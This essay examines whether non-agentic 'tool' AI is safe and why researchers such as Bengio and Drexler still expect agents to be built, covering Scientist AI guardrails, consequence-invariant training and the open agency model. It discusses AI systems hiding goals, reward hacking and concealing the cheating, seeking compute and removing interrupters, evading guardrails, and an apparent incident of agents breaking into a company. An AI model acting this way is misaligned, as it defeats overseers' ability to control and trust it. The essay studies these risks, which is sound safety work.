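# Researchers who accept that AI without goals is safe but expect agents to be built

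## The premise both sides share, and the forecast that divides them

In writing about AI risk, loss of control means that AI systems act against human wishes and people can no longer stop or correct them. Most accounts of how that might happen involve an agent, a system that has a goal and is capable enough to get around people who stand in its way. An old reply is that an AI need not have goals. It could answer questions, forecast demand or propose a drug molecule, and a person would decide what to do next.

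Several of the researchers most worried about loss of control accept the skeptics' reply that a very capable AI with no goals of its own would pose little risk of taking over. They include Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and a pioneer of modern neural networks, and Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology. But both expect people to build agents anyway. Their disagreement with the skeptics is therefore partly about how machines work, but a good deal of it is about what developers will make, what customers will buy and whether anybody can hold back.

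### Tools and agents

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent as something that observes its environment and acts in it to achieve goals. Agency comes in degrees because systems vary in intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances. A goal-directed system prefers some states of the world to others and chooses outputs to bring about the states it prefers. Its affordances are the actions open to it, such as using the internet, running code or moving money. In the paper's example, a person with locked-in syndrome may be very intelligent but has no affordances.

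In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Holden Karnofsky distinguished tools from agents by the program's last step. Both calculate which action would do best on some measure, given the data they hold. An agent then carries out that action, while a tool reports it to a person, along with its likely consequences and the other options that scored well. His standard example of a tool was a phone's route planner, which compares routes and shows the quickest, but which the driver can ignore. A self-driving car does much the same calculation and then drives the route itself.

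This is a clear way to draw the line, but it relies almost entirely on affordances, which may not match how goal-directed a system is. Suppose a company trained a route planner to maximize the time people spend in the app, and the planner came to show routes that go wrong just often enough to keep drivers checking. It never controls the car, but it selects what to display for the effect on the driver, which is the property that worries people who write about deceptive AI. A system could also run by itself and barely be an agent. In *Superintelligence 15* (2014), Katja Grace, who ran an online reading group on Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, imagined an AI that continually reads scientific papers and produces accurate, engaging science books without trying to get any particular outcome.

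"Non-agentic AI" is the current name for AI that answers, predicts or explains without choosing its outputs to bring about particular outcomes in the world. "Tool AI" is an older name for much the same idea, and it emphasizes the person who decides and acts.

### An argument in two steps

The skeptic's argument is short:

1. An AI without goals will not seek control over people.
2. Advanced AI will have no goals.

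Therefore advanced AI will not seek control over people.

The first step, the premise that AI without goals is safe, has a decent argument behind it. The usual reason to expect a capable AI to resist shutdown or gather resources is that doing so helps with almost any goal. A system told to maximize a factory's output, for example, will produce more if nobody switches it off. Staying on is then an instrumental goal, meaning one worth pursuing for the sake of another goal. A system with no other goal would not have this reason to stay on.

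The second step is the forecast that agents will be built. Bengio and Drexler reject this forecast, and they can do so while still accepting the first step, that AI without goals is safe. The safety of AI without goals is little evidence about how much danger people face from other AI systems.

The second step, that advanced AI will have no goals, is easily confused with the weaker claim that it *could* have none. A working non-agentic system would establish the weaker claim and give developers a useful alternative, but some of them might still prefer agents. The forecast also has to cover every developer. If most companies sold only tools but one company or government built a powerful agent, the second step would be false even though it described most of the market correctly.

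### What the forecast is worth

A little probability makes the structure plain. Let C be a loss-of-control catastrophe and let A be the event that somebody builds powerful agents. Then

P(C) = P(A)·P(C|A) + (1 − P(A))·P(C|not A)

P(C|A) is the probability of catastrophe if somebody builds such agents, and P(C|not A) is the probability if nobody does. The safety premise is that P(C|not A) is small, and the forecast is an estimate of P(A), the probability that somebody builds them.

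The numbers in this example are invented to show the arithmetic and are not estimates. Two people agree that P(C|A) is 0.10 and that P(C|not A) is 0.001. The first is nearly sure that agents are coming and sets P(A) at 0.95. Her overall risk is 0.95 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.001, or about 0.095. The second thinks agents very unlikely and sets P(A) at 0.05. His overall risk is 0.05 × 0.10 + 0.95 × 0.001, or about 0.006. Her figure is about sixteen times his only because their forecasts differ, so they could agree on every technical question about what agents and tools would do and still disagree this much about the risk.

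The forecast makes this much difference only because both sides accept the premise. If they thought non-agentic AI was itself fairly dangerous, and put P(C|not A) at 0.05, their totals would be about 0.098 and 0.053. Those are less than a factor of two apart, so it would hardly be worth arguing over who builds what.

The formula works only if A means the same thing in P(A) and P(C|A). In a weak sense, any program that can look up a flight and book it is an agent, and P(A) is close to 1. In a strong sense, an agent pursues long-range goals across many domains with little supervision, and people dispute whether the agents now in use come close to that. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that strong agents have a probability of 0.20 and that P(C|A) for them is 0.10. If the risk in the remaining cases is 0.001, the total risk is about 0.021. Somebody who counts flight-booking software as agents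 and raises P(A) to 0.99, but leaves P(C|A) at 0.10, will get 0.099, almost five times too much. The weak sense is usable, but most of the agents it includes are harmless, so P(C|A) has to fall to about 0.021, which leaves the total unchanged.

A skeptic may make the same mistake in reverse, concluding that agents in general are safe because today's agents do little damage. This applies the low P(C|A) of weak agents to strong ones.

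### What the premise does not grant

C covers loss of control and nothing else, so a person who accepts the safety premise has not agreed that non-agentic AI is safe.

The most obvious omission is misuse. Somebody could ask a goalless system how to build a dangerous new weapon and get a good answer. Bengio and colleagues raise this problem about the non-agentic system they propose. They add that a user could turn such a system into an agent by asking it what to do to reach some goal, doing it, reporting what happened, and asking again. Their remedies are technical guardrails, security around the system, and law. This loop makes it harder to separate a world with only tools from a world with agents, because it may take little to turn the first into the second.

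AI without goals can also cause ordinary accidents. A route planner with a bad map can send a lorry over a bridge that can't hold its weight. A more capable tool could cause a much larger accident if its plan had a disastrous side effect that nobody noticed before carrying it out. This is one reason to put P(C|not A) above zero.

An AI that answers every question correctly is valuable to whoever controls it, and more so the better it works. Bostrom thought this serious enough to cast doubt on the obvious ranking, in which a question-answering system is safer than an AI that acts on its own. The question-answering system might give enormous power to a corrupt or foolish operator, while an AI acting on its own could at least offer some protection against its operator. Few people would choose the AI that acts on its own for that reason, but the risk Bostrom describes is real, and accepting that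 AI without goals is safe does not reduce it.

### Where the idea came from

Karnofsky's post evaluated a charity, the Singularity Institute (since renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute). He was then co-executive director of GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors, and people kept asking GiveWell to look at the Institute. The Institute held that a superintelligent AI would reshape the world to suit its goals, so it wanted a theory of how to give an AI "Friendly" goals. Karnofsky declined to recommend the Institute. One of his three main objections was that it assumed an advanced AI would be an agent and barely argued for this.

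In making his own case for tools, Karnofsky mostly generalized from existing software. Search engines, chess programs and phone assistants all produce information for a person to use. Watson, the IBM system that played the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, gave its answers aloud, but it could just as well have listed its best candidates with a score beside each. Karnofsky also suspected, without much confidence, that intelligence involves considering and scoring options before executing any of them. If a programmer can separate those steps, they can leave out the execution. He concluded that tool AI "ought to be our default picture of how AGI [artificial general intelligence] will work".

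He thought agents were much more dangerous than tools, though he called tools dangerous too. He put the chance of a disastrous outcome above 90% if the Institute built an all-powerful AI and switched it on, even after a hundred of the world's best-qualified people had checked its proof of Friendliness. In the formula's terms, he thought P(C|A) was very high but that software does not naturally develop into agents.

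Some people had already told Karnofsky that teams would build agents to gain power quickly and outrace their rivals. He answered that a programmer reckless enough to do this would not stop to apply a theory of Friendliness either, so the right response was security measures to prevent the launch. This is a fair criticism of the Institute, but it doesn't show that the race will not happen, and if it does, the second step of the skeptic's argument fails.

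Eliezer Yudkowsky, the Institute's co-founder, replied later in 2012 and disputed both steps. He challenged the forecast by pointing out that most software acts without making suggestions. Computers reallocate memory without a person's permission, cars apply stability control by themselves, and trading programs place orders in microseconds. People notice the programs that consult them, but in his view these are the exception, because human advice usually takes too much effort to get or adds too little. This is a good answer to the claim that tools are the default. It is weaker as evidence that anyone will build general agents with long-range goals, since stability control is automatic but has no such goals.

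Yudkowsky disputed the safety premise, arguing that "just show me the plan" is much harder to specify than it sounds. A system might report that a certain DNA sequence yields a protein that cures cancer, a claim no human could check. If its designers require plans that people can understand, the system has to model its reader and choose among explanations. Depending on how the designers score the explanations, the search may favor ones that influence the reader over ones that inform. He allowed that such a planning system might turn out to be the best design, but denied that it was an obvious one or that building it would take different expertise from building a safe agent.

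Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, discussed a related problem in *Tools versus agents*. A tool asked to prevent human suffering might return two plans, one to kill everybody and one to cure all disease. Choosing between two plans is easy, but when the list is too long for anyone to read, something has to decide which plans to show and how to describe them.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) organized these ideas into four types of system, three of which *Superintelligence 15* sets out. An oracle only answers questions. A genie carries out a command and waits for the next one, and a sovereign acts by itself in pursuit of objectives that may be long-range. The fourth type, the tool, is a system that its makers did not design to pursue goals. Oracles and tools overlap confusingly. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, defined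 an oracle as an AI that does not act in the world except by answering questions, which leaves open whether it has goals. It could be a plain tool or a full agent allowed only to answer questions. Karnofsky had complained about this ambiguity, since most of the discussion he found was about the restricted agent. The safety premise covers an oracle only if it has no goals.

Bostrom was doubtful about tools proper. He agreed that no part of a spreadsheet program secretly wants to take over the world. But ordinary software often fails to do what its programmers intended, and he thought people survive these failures largely because the software is weak. A tool versatile enough to replace a superintelligent agent would probably have to run very powerful searches for solutions, which he thought could go wrong in two ways. The search might find a solution that meets the formal criterion in a way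 nobody wanted, and a user might then carry it out. Or the search might start to plan its own operation, and the plan might begin with acquiring more computing power and removing anyone who could interrupt. If agent-like behavior could arise this way by accident, he thought, it might be better to build an agent on purpose, so that people would know where its goals were and could inspect them.

Bostrom's evidence came from evolutionary search in hardware design. In one experiment, researchers set a search to produce an oscillator without a capacitor, a component that seemed indispensable. The winning circuit was a makeshift radio receiver that picked up signals from nearby computers and amplified them. This supports his first worry well, because the search met the criterion in a way its designers had not imagined. It gives little support to the second, because nothing in the experiment tried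 to keep itself running or to obtain resources for a longer search. Bostrom himself said that the searches of the time were far too weak for that.

The risk also depends heavily on what a system searches for. If it searches for the plan most likely to achieve a result, it ranks options by their effects on the world, and Bostrom's second worry applies directly. A system may instead search just as hard for the most accurate description of what a plan would do. It then ranks descriptions by their truth, and seizing more computers is not among the options because it is an action rather than a description. Whether designers can keep a very capable system to this second kind of search is an open technical question, which Bengio is trying to answer through his research program.

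## Yoshua Bengio: build AI without goals, because agents are being built

Bengio wants to build a very capable system that only looks for accurate descriptions of the world. He doesn't expect this to stop anyone else from building agents. He and his co-authors list many reasons companies and governments will want agents. Partly for that reason, they propose a second use for their own system, checking what agents propose to do.

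### The three pillars of agency

In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues start from decision theory, in which a rational agent has beliefs and preferences and takes the action it expects to turn out best. Because real systems only approximate this, Bengio and colleagues keep only the idea of choice. They call affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence the three "pillars" of agency. Intelligence, which covers learning, memory and reasoning, contributes to agency because a system that understands more can aim its actions better.

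They claim that an AI needs all three pillars to pose the dangers they describe, so removing any one should mitigate most kinds of loss-of-control risk. Driving software, for example, has a goal and controls a vehicle, but its knowledge covers little except roads, so it could kill somebody in a crash but not plan a takeover.

Some pillars are much harder to remove than others. Removing intelligence means giving up most of what people want from advanced AI. Affordances are hard to remove completely because somebody has to read the system's answers, and Bengio and colleagues accept that even a system confined to one computer can affect the world through its operators. They try to eliminate goal-directedness, and in case some of it survives, they also restrict affordances by letting the system output only probabilities.

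### Why a text predictor has no goals and a chatbot may

They say a system has a goal if it prefers one outcome to another and could just as well have preferred the opposite. By this test, a chess program has a goal, because its makers could have built it to lose, but an ordinary forecasting model does not.

Suppose a weather model gives rain a probability q. Its trainer scores it log q if it rains and log(1 − q) if it stays dry. If rain falls on a fraction p of such days, the average score is

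p log q + (1 − p) log(1 − q)

This is highest when q = p, so the model does best by reporting the true frequency and gains nothing from rain as such. If the trainer counts rainy days double, the best q becomes 2p/(1 + p), and a model that sees rain on 30% of days will report about 46%. Bengio and colleagues say that a model trained this way has a preference. It is a very weak one, since the model does nothing to bring on rain, but they still count it.

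Bengio and colleagues treat language models the same way. A language model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous body of human writing. Its score depends on how well it matches the writing, whatever the writing says, so they do not count it as goal-directed. Developers then usually tune the model to follow instructions and apply reinforcement learning, which adjusts a system toward outputs that earned reward. In the common version, the reward reflects people's ratings of the answers. This training favors some answers for their effect on a reader, so they count the tuned model as goal-directed.

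A plain text predictor can still be dangerous. People write in pursuit of goals, and a model that predicts what a blackmailer would write next will produce a blackmail letter in the right context. A developer can also write a goal into the prompt and add scaffolding, ordinary software that feeds the model observations and carries out its outputs. The absence of a goal from training is therefore only weak evidence of how a model will behave in use. The main difference between Bengio's proposed system and a language model is that his is supposed to estimate whether a statement is true, while a language model estimates whether a person would write it.

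### How Scientist AI would work

Bengio and colleagues propose a system called Scientist AI. It combines a world model that generates theories with an inference machine that uses them to answer questions.

The world model takes in observations and generates theories about what causes what. It weighs each theory by Bayes' rule:

P(theory | data) ∝ P(theory) × P(data | theory)

P(theory) is the prior, the weight a theory gets before anyone looks at the data, and it favors short theories. P(data | theory) measures how well the theory accounts for the observations. The world model keeps many theories and weights each one in proportion to the product of these two terms. Suppose two theories explain a drug trial equally well, but only one implies that the drug damages the liver. A system that had settled on the other theory could report with great confidence that the drug is safe. Scientist AI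 should report that the drug's safety is uncertain, because it keeps both theories.

A user then gives the inference machine a question X, including any context, and a candidate answer Y. The machine estimates P(Y | X), averaged over the theories. This can be hard even for simple questions. The probability that the grass is wet if it has rained is easy to estimate, but the probability that it has rained if the grass is wet also depends on snow, sprinklers and everything else that wets grass. Realistic questions have far too many alternatives to add up, so a neural network learns to approximate the sum by training on examples that the world model generates. Each question has one correct probability given the data and the prior, and Bengio and colleagues expect more computing power to bring the network closer to it. They hope this will reverse the usual trend of more powerful systems being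 more dangerous.

The predictor retains nothing from one query to the next, and the same question gets the same answer. An agent has to keep track of its goal and its progress, and the predictor has nowhere to store that record. A user can still supply the record from outside, which is how a loop of repeated questions turns the predictor into an agent.

Bengio and colleagues argue that a system that only answers questions can still contribute to experimental science, because choosing an experiment is a prediction problem. The system can estimate how much each possible experiment would narrow down the competing theories, and people can carry out the most informative ones and add the results to the data. This works well for a laboratory where the experiments take weeks and the thinking is the bottleneck, but it is less useful to a business that wants software to handle ten thousand customer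 complaints overnight.

### Why Bengio expects agents anyway

When the 2025 paper came out, the leading AI companies were already trying to build general agents, and Bengio and colleagues give several reasons to expect them to continue. The most obvious is profit. Private capital pays for most AI research, and they cite an estimate by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that human-level AI would have a net present value (the value today of all its future income) of about $10 quadrillion. That is orders of magnitude more than everything invested so far, so they conclude that investors have room to invest much more.

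However, the $10 quadrillion estimate is for human-level AI of any kind, not specifically for agents. If Scientist AI could do as much for science and medicine as its designers hope, some of that value would be available without agents. The incentive to build agents is only the extra value they would add.

National security gives governments a similar motive. Countries compete for military advantage, and a government that falls behind in AI may fear how its rivals will use the technology. Bengio and colleagues compare this with the Cuban Missile Crisis, when the United States and the Soviet Union both accepted a risk of nuclear war to gain a strategic edge.

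Some of their reasons are psychological. Developers stand to gain money, influence and a flattering self-image, and people with so much to gain easily persuade themselves that the risks are small. A few people would even welcome more intelligent machines replacing humanity.

They also argue that competition favors autonomy. A company whose system can finish a job unattended will tend to beat one whose system keeps stopping for instructions, so systems can become more independent even if nobody has decided that this is desirable. This is probably the most important item on the list, because it applies to cautious developers as well as reckless ones. They think only global coordination can end this race, and hope that a safe alternative would make an agreement easier to reach.

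The list supports a high P(A), the probability that somebody builds powerful agents, but Bengio and colleagues attach no probability or date to it. They add that even worried people might have a motive to build a superintelligent agent, because they might need one to defend themselves if somebody else's AI escaped human control. One planned use of Scientist AI is to help researchers find out whether anyone can build such an agent safely.

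### A guardrail for other people's agents

Bengio and colleagues concede that agents "may be developed in spite of the risks", so they designed Scientist AI to also work as a guardrail, which checks an AI's output before it can affect anything.

Suppose a company's agent proposes to delete old backup files, and the company has a rule against destroying customers' data. Scientist AI would list the plausible readings of the rule. It would then estimate the probability that the deletion violates at least one of them, and the surrounding software would block the deletion if that probability exceeded a threshold. Considering several readings is meant to stop an agent from acting on one convenient interpretation.

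In the formula for total risk, the guardrail doesn't change P(A) but is meant to lower P(C|A), the probability of catastrophe if somebody builds powerful agents. Bengio's program is therefore useful even if his forecast is right and he persuades nobody to give up agents.

The fact that others are building agents also makes the program harder. Bengio and colleagues say the guardrail must be at least as capable as the agent it guards, or the agent may find a way around it. Scientist AI would then have to keep up with whatever the richest companies build. Bengio and colleagues planned to adapt an existing language model for the job first and train the full system from scratch later. They are not sure that even the full system could guarantee safety against an agent that hides its goals.

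### Training that ignores consequences

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) take up a problem that the earlier paper had left for further research. A system might develop goal-directed behavior that its designers never specified and may be unable to detect from its answers. They call this implicit agency, and they see two main sources of it in current methods. A model that learns from human writing may pick up human drives, and training on human ratings rewards answers for their effects on the raters.

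Their remedy is consequence-invariant training. The trainer fixes the dataset and the prior in advance, and adjusts the predictor only to bring it closer to the correct Bayesian answer. Nobody rewards or penalizes it for what happens after people use its predictions. This rules out some practices that look innocent, such as a company releasing five versions of a forecaster and keeping the one whose forecasts came true most often. That version may have modeled the world best, or its forecasts may have nudged people into behaving more predictably. The company could still record what happened and include it in the dataset for a later training run, but only as evidence.

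The predictor may still forecast consequences. It can predict that a plan would probably kill people, as long as training has not favored versions of the predictor that make those deaths more or less likely.

A toy example in the paper shows what the mathematical version of this condition rules out. A marker moves one step left or right along a line each turn. A forecaster publishes a probability that it will move right, and any forecast between 1/4 and 3/4 becomes the true probability. The forecaster could therefore steer the marker anywhere along the line while its forecasts stayed correct, so scoring them for accuracy would not reveal the steering.

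Consequence-invariance, applied to the predictor itself, adds a symmetry requirement. If two futures are mirror images and the prior treats them alike, the predictor must too. When the marker is at position 0, the predictor must give left and right equal chances. This excludes a forecaster steering toward position 5, which would have to favor right. But Bengio and colleagues point out that it does not exclude a forecaster that steers toward 0 from both sides, because that forecaster satisfies the symmetry. How much the condition protects people in practice depends on how many such symmetries the real world has, which they do not work out.

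They also require the training process, rather than a half-trained predictor, to satisfy the condition, because a half-trained predictor's random errors will almost certainly break the symmetry. The remaining worry is that such a process could still produce a dangerous predictor by bad luck.

### The safety bound

The paper's main result, Theorem 5.26, puts a limit on that bad luck. Bengio and colleagues pick a harmful event, such as an AI system escaping human oversight. A predictor counts as dangerous if using it behind its guardrail would raise the log-odds of that event too far above what they would be if the system never answered at all. (For a probability p, the log-odds are log(p/(1 − p)).) They then sort predictors into "loss bands", so that all the predictors in a band have about the same training error. The theorem is

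P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the network's settings are still random. Training can multiply the share in any band by at most C_bad. Suppose R_shell is one in a billion. If C_bad is 1,000, the probability of a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million. If C_bad is a billion, the limit is 1, so the theorem guarantees nothing.

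The proof is short. Within each band, the dangerous share after training is at most C_bad times the share before training, which is at most R_shell. The average over the bands is therefore at most C_bad × R_shell. The only difficulty is showing that C_bad and R_shell are small.

The case for a small R_shell is that serious harm takes many coordinated mistakes. Bengio and colleagues imagine a predictor that screens a mental-health chatbot's replies. To harm 100 users badly, the predictor might have to wrongly approve 100 risky replies to each of them. If 1% of the predictors in a band would make any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000.

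They offer this only to give a sense of scale. The theorem does not assume independence, and a neural network's mistakes often have a common cause. A network that wrongly treated all encouragement as harmless might approve all 10,000 replies. If 1% of networks had that flaw, the share would be 1%. Bengio and colleagues recognize that a systematic misunderstanding could be dangerous, but they expect it to be rare because training also tests the predictor on paraphrases, implications and contradictions, where the misunderstanding should show up as error. This is plausible, but it depends on how real networks learn, which the theorem cannot establish.

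C_bad should be small, the argument goes, because training contains no signal that favors harm. Dangerous predictors would be concentrated only by accident, for instance if some feature that makes a predictor accurate also tended to make it dangerous.

Nobody can compute either quantity directly. Researchers could train many networks and search for dangerous ones within a band. Finding many would refute the claim that the share is small, but finding none would not prove it. R_shell is especially hard to measure because random networks predict so badly that hardly any would land in the low-error bands where a useful predictor belongs.

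The safety argument also depends on the ideal predictor being safe behind its guardrail, which does not follow from each answer being safe. Suppose the guardrail blocks any answer that would raise the log-odds of a disaster by 0.01 or more. A thousand answers just under the limit could, if their effects added up, raise the log-odds by nearly 10, enough to take the probability of a disaster from 1 in 10,000 to about 2 in 3. Bengio and colleagues say that designers must check or assume that this does not happen, and suggest that a fixed risk budget for the whole deployment might help.

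The paper's appendix has a simpler result that doesn't require C_bad to be small. With unlimited computing power, the predictor approaches the ideal one, so it is safe if the ideal one is. But people will use a predictor trained with limited computing power, and the result doesn't cover that case.

The theorem covers only misalignment that arises inside the predictor. It doesn't cover misuse, honest mistakes due to poor data, or interactions between several predictors. Bengio and colleagues also state that the guarantees "do not preclude the use of the Predictor as part of an agentic system". So even if every assumption holds, their argument supports the safety premise only for the predictor itself, and it doesn't change the forecast that people will build agents.

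### Could anyone build such a predictor?

The paper is theoretical, and whether a real system would meet its conditions is a separate matter. Bengio and colleagues raise several objections themselves.

One objection is that a network might contain a goal-seeking process that never shows in its stated reasoning. Researchers call the problem of getting a model to report what it has learned "eliciting latent knowledge". The proposed predictor is paired with an Explainer, which generates intermediate claims in plain language, and the predictor assigns a probability to each. A false reassurance would need a whole chain of claims that fit together and also fit the data. Bengio and colleagues admit that this is only a partial solution, because a network may contain information that it cannot put into words. For the rest, they rely on the argument that dangerous patterns are rare, so their answer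 to the objection is only as strong as the case that R_shell and C_bad are small.

In 2025 Bengio and colleagues had considered a related worry, that a theory in the world model might carry a hidden agenda. They argued that an agenda would make the theory longer to describe, which would lower its prior weight. Ten extra bits would cut that weight by a factor of 1,024. They also argued that any effort put into plotting would leave less for accurate prediction. They thought this made a hidden agenda unlikely but called for more research.

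Forecasts that make themselves true are a problem even for a predictor with no hidden goal. If a trusted system gives a bank a 90% chance of failing, depositors may withdraw their money and make 90% about right. If it gives 2%, they stay calm and 2% is about right. Since either forecast would be accurate, accuracy can't be used to choose between them. The solution proposed in 2025 was to ask what would happen if nobody saw the forecast. That removes the forecast's influence, but the answer may be wrong once depositors read it. In the 2026 design, the predictor works out the effect of publishing each number. The scaffolding then chooses among the numbers that would be accurate once published, using a written rule such as preferring the one with the lower risk of harm. Somebody still chooses which future to encourage, but the choice is written in code that people can inspect.

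A more basic objection is that no one can do exact Bayesian inference on a problem this large, or collect unlimited data. Bengio and colleagues reply that their claims about accuracy hold only in the limit, and that in practice the system should leave wide margins and decline to answer when it is too uncertain. They add that an approximation error does not by itself give the predictor a reason to try to influence events. This is a fair reply about goals, but people paying for an agent to get things done will dislike a guardrail that often declines to answer.

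Before training, software must also label every record as either an established fact or something somebody said. If a Flat Earth website claims that the Earth is accelerating upward, the record should state only that the website made the claim, and the predictor must infer whether the claim is true. Bengio and colleagues specify what this software must do but do not provide a finished method. They also say that the predictor should not start from an existing language model, because those models were trained on unlabeled text. A developer who wanted a predictor as capable as the best current systems would therefore probably have to pay for a very large training run from scratch.

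The objection closest to the forecast that agents will be built is that a competitive AI has to be active. It must search, run code, ask questions and adapt to what it finds. Bengio and colleagues reply that scaffolding can do all this while the predictor stays disinterested, so the system's goals are in code that people can read. They may well be right that this is safer than having the goals hidden in a neural network. But the complete system can then be an agent, and they leave the safety of agents built this way to future work.

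### LawZero's shorter-term goals

Bengio pursues this research at LawZero, a nonprofit where he is co-president and scientific director. Later in 2026, he told CBS News in *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says* that he now expects things to go wrong sooner than he used to. He mentioned the cyber abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model and the incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. LawZero had therefore shifted its research toward goals that could have an effect earlier.

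Bengio told CBS News that the immediate aim is to show that AI can be trained in a way that does not almost always lead to reward hacking, in which a system cheats to earn its reward and tries to hide the cheating. This target is more modest than a full Scientist AI, but it is compatible with the 2025 plan, which already included quicker and weaker measures in case dangerous agents arrived early.

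He explained the difference with an analogy about speeding. Developers now act like someone who rewards drivers for arriving quickly and puts speed detectors along the highway, so the drivers learn where the detectors are and slow down only there. Bengio would rather have a driver who believes God is always watching. But that driver still wants to reach a destination, so the analogy fits a well-behaved agent better than a predictor with no goals.

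## Eric Drexler: agents are unnecessary, but easy to make

Bengio expects companies to build agents largely because agents will be worth a great deal to them. Drexler doubts that the most dangerous kind of agent would be worth much. This kind, called a general agent below, is a single system that can do almost anything, modifies itself and pursues open-ended goals. He has still expected for years that somebody will build one.

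### Intelligence as a set of services

In much of the older writing on superintelligence, a general intelligence is one machine that can learn any task. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a technical report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Drexler started from the idea that people would want such a machine to do new things on request. A collection of systems can do that too, if some of them can build new systems. He called this "comprehensive AI services", where a service is any task that a system performs for a client (a person or another program).

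Suppose a hospital wants software that reads an unusual kind of scan. It asks a development service, which finds out what the doctors need, then trains, tests and delivers a model. Neither the service nor the scan reader has to know how to do the other's job. But with a good enough development service, the hospital can get almost any software it can describe.

This separates learning from doing, which go together in people. Drexler imagines an expert who can't form new long-term memories because of a drug. The expert could still solve hard problems but would learn nothing from them. Developers can likewise release software that doesn't learn while in use, which makes it easier to test. Learning centrally is also faster. If a driving system needs a million hours of experience, one car driving day and night would take about 114 years to collect it, while 10,000 cars that pool their records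 would take 100 hours.

He applies the same reasoning to AI research. If machines can gradually take over every human task, they can take over the tasks involved in AI research too. Earlier accounts of an "intelligence explosion", in which AI speeds up the development of better AI, usually involved an agent that rewrites itself. Drexler sees no need for one, because different systems can design chips, write benchmarks and choose network architectures. By 2017 researchers were already using automated searches to find better network designs, although people still had to define what the search covered. This is a good argument that fast progress doesn't require a general agent. Whether developers will find it easier to use services than agents depends on how the technology turns out.

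Scott Alexander illustrated the idea with Google Translate in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review*. A superintelligent version might handle complicated puns across hundreds of languages, but it would still be a translation app. The example works partly because translation has an obvious end, when the app outputs the translated text. Running a company or fighting a war has no such end, so Drexler needs to show that people can divide large, open-ended jobs into tasks that have one.

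### Designing a drug without a general agent

He does this by copying how organizations already work. In *The Open Agency Model*, he gives drug development as an example of a task that suits this approach.

Suppose a company wants a painkiller that doesn't cause dependence. Several models, working separately, propose molecules and plans for testing them. Other models look for faults, such as likely liver damage or a molecule that costs too much to manufacture. All this work produces only documents, and nothing happens in the laboratory until the company's scientists choose a proposal, ask for changes or reject them all.

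Say they choose a plan to make 40 compounds and test them on nerve cells. They give a laboratory system $200,000 and six weeks to carry it out. This system is an agent in the ordinary sense, since it acts to get a result, and it may need a lot of intelligence to run the robots well. But it has no authority to start a clinical trial or hire another laboratory. A separate system compares the results with the plan and alerts the scientists if something looks wrong. If nobody can predict which compounds will reach the brain, the company orders a new service to predict this. After six weeks the scientists decide what to do next.

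In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler points out that people built spacecraft that reached the Moon although no one understood every part. He thinks smarter systems would improve every part of such a project, and that people wouldn't have to keep them weak to stay in control, because the limits would be on money, time and authority.

Yudkowsky's complaint about plans that no human can check applies here too. If the molecules work for reasons that nobody at the company can follow, the scientists are choosing between summaries. Besides rival critics, Drexler proposes changing how developers score an adviser. An adviser that is scored on whether the client says yes will learn to oversell. Developers could instead score it on how well things would turn out if the client said yes, so that persuading the client would not raise its score. He concedes that competition may still favor advisers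 that tell clients what they want to hear.

Some critics think that dividing the work only hides the dangerous part. If inventing the drug takes a generally intelligent system, one of the services will have to be generally intelligent or the project will fail, and the developers will have to make that service safe. Drexler, however, would happily put a very capable model in several roles, and he writes in *The Open Agency Model* that "division of labor does not imply division of competence". For safety, he relies on giving the models competing jobs and no shared memory, so that they have little opportunity to collude.

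That protection depends on how different the models are from one another. If three critics each miss 10% of serious flaws and their errors are independent, all three will miss the same flaw only 0.1% of the time. If they are copies of one model and tend to miss the same flaws, the figure could be as high as 10%. Drexler thinks developers can make the models different enough through training and prompting. Perhaps they can, but using one model for everything is cheaper, and a company in a hurry may not pay to make them different.

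### "No compelling value"

Drexler says general agents offer "no compelling value". People value AI for what it gets done, such as driving a car or proving a theorem. A set of AI services that includes one for making new services can eventually do any task a general agent could.

This is close to being true by definition. Drexler says that the "comprehensive" in his phrase means effectively the same as the "general" in artificial general intelligence. But buyers also care about price, speed and effort, and an agent could be better on those while doing exactly the same tasks. Some writers also expect agents to do the work better.

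So he needs a second argument, that a general agent would be harder to build and to trust. Its developers would have to solve every problem that service developers solve, then combine the solutions in a single system that also modifies itself. Services can be tested one at a time, and parts that work can be reused in other products. If an agent keeps modifying itself, nobody can be sure that the version in use is the one that passed the tests.

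Language models weakened this second argument. Drexler had imagined specialized systems for specialized jobs, but a single language model can translate, write code and answer questions about chemistry. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, which still accepts much of the report, illustrates the economics with a made-up price of $1 trillion to automate each task. Automating ten tasks would cost $10 trillion if each needed its own system, but much less if most of the first trillion went into a general model that could then learn the other nine cheaply.

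When Drexler revisited his report in 2023, he conceded that language models "significantly (but not decisively)" undercut his argument about complexity. He added that general models make specialized systems easier to produce, since developers can adapt one model to many narrow jobs. In *My agents are working. Are yours?* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark credits Drexler with foreseeing, before ChatGPT, that people would first encounter powerful AI as a collection of services.

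A general model doesn't contradict Drexler's view, because it is not the same as a general agent. *Agenty AGI* (2022) explains that his distinction concerns a system's goals rather than its knowledge. Software is more of an agent when its goals cover many domains and long periods. A model that knows an enormous amount but answers one question at a time is still providing a service. However, Drexler did lose a reason to think that a general agent would be difficult to make.

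### Bounded goals and power-seeking

Drexler accepts that many goals would give an AI a reason to preserve itself and gather resources, but he thinks this applies mainly to open-ended goals. The laboratory system in the example has six weeks and $200,000. Surviving into the seventh week would not help it finish, and owning a second laboratory would waste money. He expects developers who optimize such a system to make it quicker and cheaper, which pushes it toward using fewer resources.

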